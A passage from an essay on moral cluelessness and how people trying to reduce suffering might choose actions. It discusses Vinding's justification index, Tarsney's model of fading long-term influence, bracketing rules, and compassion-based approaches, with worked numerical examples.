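| Donate | −2 to 10 | 4 | 6 | 4/6 | Either choice permitted |
| Donate, with 1 extra unit | −1 to 11 | 5 | 6 | 5/6 | Either choice permitted |
| Donate, with 2 extra units | 0 to 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | Either choice permitted |
| Donate, with 3 extra units | 1 to 13 | 7 | 6 | 1 | Donating required |

Each of the first two extra units strengthens the case for donating, but neither makes a difference under maximality. Vinding chose the midpoint because a higher point would build in optimism and a lower one would build in pessimism. He does not claim the midpoint is the best measure, and he thinks the general case for degrees would hold even if that measure failed.

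The index handles outliers badly. Suppose that nearly every function gives an action a value of 10 but one gives it −1,000. The midpoint is −495 and the half-width is 505, so the index favours doing nothing to a degree of 0.98. A single outlier can therefore reverse a comparison under Vinding's index, although he had criticised maximality for letting one block a comparison.

A commenter asked what "outlier" could mean, since a function belongs in the representor only if no other is more plausible. Vinding answered that plausibility fades gradually, so functions near the boundary only just qualify. If he is right, the functions that set the ends of a range may be among those that only just qualify, so his index relies on the wrong functions. He suggests giving better-supported functions more influence, but leaves the details to future research.

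### Adding the same background to both options

Clifton objected that the index can reverse its ranking when we add the same background consequences to both options. Vinding gave an example with four probability functions:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
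| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

All the half-widths are 1, so A is ahead by 1/2 on the index before we add the background, and B is ahead by 1/2 afterwards. Yet adding the background doesn't change the difference between A and B on any function. A is still better by 1 on the first and fourth functions and worse by 1 on the other two.

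Vinding replied that the reversal may be legitimate, because the background should change our expectations of the two total outcomes in different ways. He added that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that he finds what maximality implies in the torture case much worse.

The objection is still serious for someone who wants to compare total consequences, because the background then includes everything the choice leaves unchanged, such as any suffering in distant galaxies. A donor would have to estimate all of it before choosing between two charities on Earth. Clifton prefers to compare options by the midpoint of the differences between them. In this example the differences range from −1 to 1, so the midpoint is 0 and A and B rank equally with or without the background. But he notes that this rule can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above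 A.

### Vague ranges and small benefits

DiGiovanni doubts that we can use any such index for real choices, because we know too little about where the ranges end. When he considers the total consequences of two actions, he sees no reason to think the possible gain is larger or smaller than the possible loss.

This matters most when a modest, certain benefit comes with enormous unknown effects. Suppose a project is certain to do 60 units of good, and its long-run effects range from −60,000 to 60,000. The index favours the project over doing nothing by 60/60,000, or 0.001. Nobody can estimate the long-run effects of a donation to within a third of one per cent, yet lowering the bottom of the long-run range by that much, to −60,200, moves the midpoint for the whole project from 60 to −40, and the index then favours doing nothing.

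Vinding agrees that we may be unable to tell which option is better when the index is close to zero, but he expects far fewer such cases than maximality leaves undecided. He also points out that small improvements still shift a vague estimate slightly. He suggests comparing the strategy that seems best with the one that seems worst, because that difference should be easier to see. This comparison could tell people what to avoid, but it would not show that the seemingly best strategy is better than doing nothing, which is what a donor needs to know.

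### Whether capacity building escapes the problem

Vinding thinks we should back the best-justified strategies in proportion to how well supported they are. His leading candidates are two forms of capacity building: doing research to improve our estimates of what works, and growing flexible resources, mainly money and capable people. Better-informed successors can put these resources to uses that nobody has thought of yet. He also argues that past discoveries have reversed the case for specific large-scale projects more often than the case for quiet capacity building. If more such discoveries lie ahead, we have reason to prepare for them.

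The successors must still want to reduce suffering. Vinding cites long-term studies in which people's values remained fairly stable through adulthood, and points to Peter Singer, who has written about charitable giving and animal suffering for more than five decades. This is good evidence about the next few decades, but not much evidence about who will control a movement's money in two hundred years.

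DiGiovanni's main objection is about side effects. Any real programme of capacity building hires particular people, spreads particular ideas and puts money in particular places. He thinks it very plausible that this will have large unintended effects on events that fix the course of the future for a very long time. For example, a group that studies worst-case futures might give ideas to someone who wants to bring one about. If he is right, capacity building is in the same position as bednets, whose side effects seem to outweigh their direct benefit.

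Vinding accepts that capacity building is far from robust and may have large side effects. But he thinks it "a big leap" to infer that we cannot compare capacity building with anything else, since uncertain side effects may weaken a comparison without making it impossible. He finds the arguments for capacity building stronger than those against it. Unawareness may even count in favour of capacity building, since much of its value comes from letting us respond to what we later discover, though he admits this point needs more work. DiGiovanni answers that we understand the side effects so poorly that even the degree of justification becomes too vague to use, and that anyone who thinks otherwise about a particular pair of strategies has to show why.

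DiGiovanni's argument about side effects is stronger than Vinding's. Keeping a programme small and quiet limits the harm it can do directly, but it also limits the good. For the programme to matter in the long run, its successors must eventually do something large, which will have large side effects too. Vinding's case therefore depends on those successors being able to judge such effects better than we can. Research might make that possible, and a modest amount of it has already uncovered considerations that earlier altruists had missed. So far, however, these discoveries have mostly revealed problems with existing plans, rather than plans whose total effects anyone can confidently call good.

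## Whether to act only on the consequences we can assess

If nobody can be confident that a plan's total effects are good, we could choose by the effects we can assess and ignore the rest. In practice this favours near-term work, chosen for the suffering it prevents within years or decades. In her 2020 talk, Hilary Greaves drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same problem, suggesting a turn to projects that aim at the far future from the start, such as reducing the risk of human extinction or of a permanent dystopia. Her reasoning seems to be that long-term effects determine an action's total value, so we should look at them first.

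Friederich thinks this makes cluelessness no better and sometimes makes it worse. He distinguishes insensitive causes, which would still have their effects under many background conditions, from sensitive ones. Pressing a switch is an insensitive cause because it lights the lamp whatever the weather. Helping an old lady across the road is a sensitive cause because it has its far-off effects only if countless other things also happen, and Friederich thinks we can ignore those effects. The effects of insensitive causes matter, but we can often study them when a charity works in the near term.

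GiveWell asked whether bednets breed resistant mosquitoes, damage local markets for nets, cause unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and it concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefit. A larger worry is that saving lives leads to overpopulation and ecological collapse. Friederich replies that writers predicted such a collapse in 1948 and again in 1968, but that life expectancy has since risen, child mortality has fallen, and no catastrophe on that scale has followed.

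Long-term projects usually set off several insensitive causes at once, with opposing effects. Research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could lead to a working technology, but it could also persuade politicians that they need not cut emissions, and so increase warming. Even a small trial might have that effect, so we can't simply test it. Similarly, reducing nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting, and research on dangerous pathogens could cause an outbreak. Friederich accepts that a long-term focus is defensible if we live at a time when humanity's survival or lasting values are at stake, but denies that it solves the problem of cluelessness.

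He is more convincing about long-term projects than about bednets. GiveWell could check for resistant mosquitoes because they appear within a few years, but we have no record of what a larger population does over thousands of generations. Life expectancy and child mortality also leave out farmed animals, whose numbers may grow with the human population. The total effects of near-term work are therefore as uncertain as those of anything else. Near-term work differs in that we can check some of its effects, but we still need a reason to base our decisions on those.

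### How influence fades with time

Long-term effects might matter less than they seem to because they are unlikely to last. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) models this by comparing two grants of $1 million. One pays for health programmes in poor countries and yields 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is meant to make civilisation more likely to still exist in a thousand years, and the model counts its benefits only from then on.

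The second grant makes a difference until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. This is either a catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the grant saved, or the rise of another civilisation where ours would have died out. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the difference lasts at least t years is e^(−rt). If r is 0.0001, this chance is about 90% for 1,000 years and 37% for 10,000.

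If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the long-term grant is

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, or roughly p × v ÷ r unless r is extremely small.

Here p is the increase in the probability that civilisation survives the first thousand years, and v is the value of its existence per year. Tarsney deliberately sets p very low. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked only on civilisation's survival for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportionate share of that effort. This gives a p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, or 600,000 times the benefit of the health grant.

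In a second version, humanity settles space at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million people on average. The value at stake then grows roughly with the cube of time, though the exponential decay eventually overtakes it. The table shows the long-term grant's value as a multiple of the health grant's.

| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
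|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |

The long-term grant is the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 with space settlement, or one event every 7,400 years. Without space settlement, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. These thresholds depend heavily on the cautious guesses for p and v. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and v were a hundred times larger, the threshold without space settlement would rise to 0.006.

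Uncertainty about r raises the expected value of the long-term grant. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as 0.000001. Those two possibilities alone make the grant worth about 47 times as much as the health programme, so someone who simply maximises expected value should choose it. But nearly all of its advantage may come from outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and Tarsney suspects that basing the choice on such tiny probabilities is a form of fanaticism. He concludes that the difficulty of prediction is a serious but not fatal challenge to longtermism.

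The model is less encouraging for people trying to reduce suffering. Tarsney expects r to be higher for projects that change values or institutions than for projects that prevent extinction, because later generations can more easily undo such changes, or make them without our help. The effects of moral advocacy would therefore fade faster.

The model also treats the survival of civilisation as good and leaves out harmful side effects. Suppose we don't know whether a project makes its target more or less likely, so that p may lie anywhere between −2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With space settlement and r at 0.00001, the project could then do anything from 33,000 times as much good as the health grant to an equal amount of harm. Fading would solve this problem only if we could be sure it was fast. Then the long-term side effects of bednets would shrink too, and near-term work would clearly be better.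 Tarsney's own point about small chances of slow fading makes it hard to be so sure.

### Giving a little weight to a narrower view

In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Magnus Vinding asks what would follow if we were clueless about total consequences, though he doubts that we are. He builds on an earlier essay in which he argued that even a pure consequentialist would still have guidance.

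His example is someone who gives 95% weight to unrestricted consequentialism, on which all consequences count, and 5% to a version limited to the consequences we can realistically assess. If we are clueless, the unrestricted view recommends nothing. The limited view still recommends relieving suffering that we can see how to relieve, so the person follows it, even though they find it far less plausible. The result would be the same if they gave the limited view any weight above zero.

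The argument works only if we ignore a view that makes no recommendation. It fails if we average the two views. Suppose a donation is worth 10 on the limited view and anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000 on the unrestricted one. If we give the limited view 5% of the weight, the average runs from −949.5 to 950.5, so we still can't tell whether the donation does more good than harm.

Vinding gives several reasons for granting the limited view some weight. If someone were suffering intensely beside us and we could easily help, most of us would think it right to help without knowing the long-run effects. He also appeals to the principle that we can have a duty to do something only if we can do it. If we can't deliberately steer the far future, we have no duty to steer it, or at most a weaker one. Economists also often discount future benefits, partly because they are uncertain that there will be a future,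 although Vinding would mostly treat that uncertainty as a matter of prediction, not moral weight.

Vinding offers two toy models of such a view. The first combines an exponential discount with steady population growth, which puts 99% of the value we can influence within the next 700 years. The second uses a different discount rate and cubic growth, as if humanity were spreading through space, which puts virtually all the value within 10,000 years. He calls the result "medium-termism". He says that other settings could give much shorter or longer horizons, and Anthony DiGiovanni sees a problem with this.

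DiGiovanni accepts that if one view permits two options and every other view we take seriously permits only the first, we should choose the first. But views that count consequences over different lengths of time may favour different options. He imagines choosing between giving money to the Humane Slaughter Association, which tries to reduce animals' suffering at slaughter, and spending it on yourself. The donation helps farmed animals soon, but after some time T it might raise the price of meat from larger animals and so increase wild animal suffering, perhaps because less grazing leaves more land for wild animals. A view that counts only consequences before T favours donating, while one that counts later consequences too may favour spending the money on yourself. Unless we have a reason to give one of these views more weight, we are again clueless about which option to choose.

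Vinding replied that his approach does not depend on discount rates, which are only one example of how to limit the scope. DiGiovanni answered that any limit needs a reason for including exactly these consequences. He seems right. Limiting ourselves to what we can "assess" doesn't settle the slaughter case, because we can partly assess the effect on wild animals, and we would still have to decide how much assessment is enough.

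### Bracketing

In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al. propose bracketing, a rule that sets aside the consequences we are clueless about, without choosing a cutoff date. Its defenders offer it as an alternative to maximising total expected value, not as a shortcut to that goal. It also differs from discounting later effects, since we may be clueless about some early ones.

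Their main example is the choice between bednets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, with invented numbers. Bednets give one child a benefit of 10, and the wish gives another child a benefit of 1. Future generations get 50 if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30% if you pay for the wish, but anywhere from 20% to 80% if you pay for bednets. The wish therefore has an expected total of 6, and the bednets have one between −60 and 30. Maximality permits either choice. (Kollin and colleagues start the range for bednets at 30%, but bednets would then never be better for future generations than the wish.)

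There are two ways to bracket. The bottom-up version compares the options for each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the rest. Here future generations can expect 5 from the wish and anything from −70 to 20 from bednets, so this version drops them. That leaves 10 for bednets and 1 for the wish, so bednets rank higher. The top-down version compares the options for groups of beneficiaries, using the largest groups for which the comparison is clear, meaning that adding anyone else would make it unclear. It ranks one option higher if that option is better for at least one of these groups and the other is better for none. Here the only such group is the two children, because the comparison is unclear for any group that includes future generations, so bednets rank higher again.

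The two versions can also disagree. Suppose we have no idea how likely some event is, so its probability may be anything from 0 to 1. The numbers below are units of suffering prevented.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, if it does not | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
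| Option B, if it does not | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option A is certainly better for Person 1. For Person 2 it is better only if the event's probability is above two-thirds, and for Person 3 only if it is below one-third, so both comparisons are unclear. Under bottom-up bracketing, we drop these two people and choose A. But the total for all three people is clear, because B prevents 20 units and A prevents 11 whether or not the event happens. Under top-down bracketing, we keep the whole group and choose B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because they think a theory of bracketing should agree with ordinary consequentialism whenever the total comparison is clear.

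Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term work, because we usually know more about what is good for people alive now than for those in the far future. Longtermists sometimes reply that a few events, such as extinction or the founding of a permanently good civilisation, would make everything after them predictable. Kollin and colleagues answer that even if we could judge such events, we would not know whether our actions made them more likely.

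Top-down bracketing gives no answer when two of the largest clear groups lead to opposite verdicts. Jesse Clifton, one of the co-authors, gives the example of a campaign to reduce meat-eating. It spares farmed animals terrible suffering but might increase suffering among wild animals by leaving them more habitat. If we are clueless about both groups together, one of the largest clear groups contains the farmed animals and gives a reason for the campaign, while another contains the wild animals and gives a reason against it. The rule then permits either choice. Clifton doesn't claim that real campaigns work this way, but his example has the same structure as the slaughter example. The rule that DiGiovanni considers a relatively promising way to draw the line may therefore leave his own case undecided.

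Both versions can also rank option A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time might keep trading until they had something worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by excluding plans that lead to such losses. But they suspect that their rule for sequences of choices may fail to recommend gathering information when we clearly should, which would be a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to fund research into what reduces suffering.

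### The case for starting with individuals

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends choosing A in the three-person example. Person 1 could object to B, because B is certainly worse for them. The other two could not object to either option, because neither is clearly better for them. If reasons to help come from individuals, we have a reason to choose A, from Person 1, and no reason to choose B.

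A case with infinitely many people supports the idea of looking at individuals first. Suppose there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, with no upper or lower limit. If everyone's welfare rises by 100, there is still exactly one person at every level, so someone who looks only at how many people are at each level sees no improvement, even though everyone is much better off.

Starting with individuals also answers DiGiovanni's earlier objection that we can reach whichever conclusion we like by choosing how to divide up the consequences. We could say we are confident about the lives bednets save and clueless about everything else, but we could equally say we are confident that bednets make some possible happy future less likely and clueless about everything else. *Impartial Partially* fixes the division in advance by considering each individual's whole prospect, including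 near and distant effects.

For someone who wants to reduce suffering, though, the verdict for A is hard to accept, because we know before choosing that A allows nine more units of suffering. One judge also questioned whether A harms nobody. If we use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would receive 20 under B, A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. A defender can reply that Twiggy is a label and not a person, but this requires a theory of who counts as the same individual across different outcomes.

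Clifton and DiGiovanni, both judges, liked the argument but doubted that it would guide real decisions. Almost any choice changes who will exist. Clifton imagines Alice, who will have a happy life if we choose A and will never exist if we choose B. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero, A is clearly better for Alice, so she stays in the calculation. So do vast numbers of other possible people, some better off under A and some under B, and we are clueless about the balance. DiGiovanni expects the same problem with bednets, which seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

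*Impartial Partially* replied that an unclear verdict is sometimes the right one. Suppose an action would save Mel from malaria but might also bring Alice into existence to suffer terribly, and we have no idea how likely that is. It is then permissible either to act or not to act. If Alice might instead be happy, her possible existence gives us no clear reason either way, so we should act for Mel's sake.

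That second answer does not work on suffering-focused views that give happiness no weight. On these views, a chance that Alice will be happy cannot make up for a chance that she will suffer, so she always counts against the option that would create her. Every option would create some future sufferers whom its alternatives would not, so bottom-up bracketing seems likely to give less guidance on these views than on others.

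One response is to compare regions of space and time instead of people, since the same regions exist whatever we choose. Clifton thinks this would guide action much better, but he admits that regions don't seem to matter morally. DiGiovanni finds brief moments in a person's life a more plausible unit than whole persons. Clifton is not fully convinced of bracketing, partly because he expects a new theory to have unnoticed problems.

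### Compassion and divided resources

Vinding also suggests asking what a compassionate and principled person would do, an approach that doesn't depend on any consequentialist view. His example is a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale and who can stop them at once. Suppose all the general's other moral views give no guidance because the long-term effects are so uncertain. A compassionate general would still stop the torture, and Vinding thinks this is clearly right.

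Vinding argues that compassion can also support doing good effectively. If you could save either 10 chickens or 1,000 from being boiled alive, saving the 1,000 would be more compassionate, even if you had no idea which choice led to less suffering across all time. Likewise, a donor might prefer a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering to one picked at random. Vinding treats this reasoning as a fallback for when other views give no guidance. He adds that if we really were clueless, nobody could use distant consequences to excuse callousness.

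The general's case is persuasive because nobody has to compare one group of victims with another. The slaughter example is harder because a compassionate person cares about both farmed and wild animals, and compassion alone does not settle how far to follow the effects of a donation. Still, a virtue, unlike a decision rule, doesn't need an exact boundary. We can recognise indifference to suffering in front of us without a theory of how much effects in the year 3000 should count.

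Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, divides his resources between reducing suffering in the near term and reducing it across all time, which he treats as separate goals. He wrote in 2015 that "splitting is rational if you have more than one utility function". A utility function measures how much someone values each outcome. He devotes at least 40% of his resources to short-term efforts.

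The weights matter more in Tomasik's policy than in Vinding's example. Vinding's donor gives the limited view only 5% of the weight but follows it completely, because the other view recommends nothing. Tomasik gives part of his resources to each goal, which makes sense only if the long-term goal still offers some guidance. Someone who is clueless about total consequences has no more reason to expect the long-term share to reduce suffering than any other use of the money. Dividing the money keeps them from neglecting suffering they know how to prevent, but it doesn't make the long-term share less likely to backfire.
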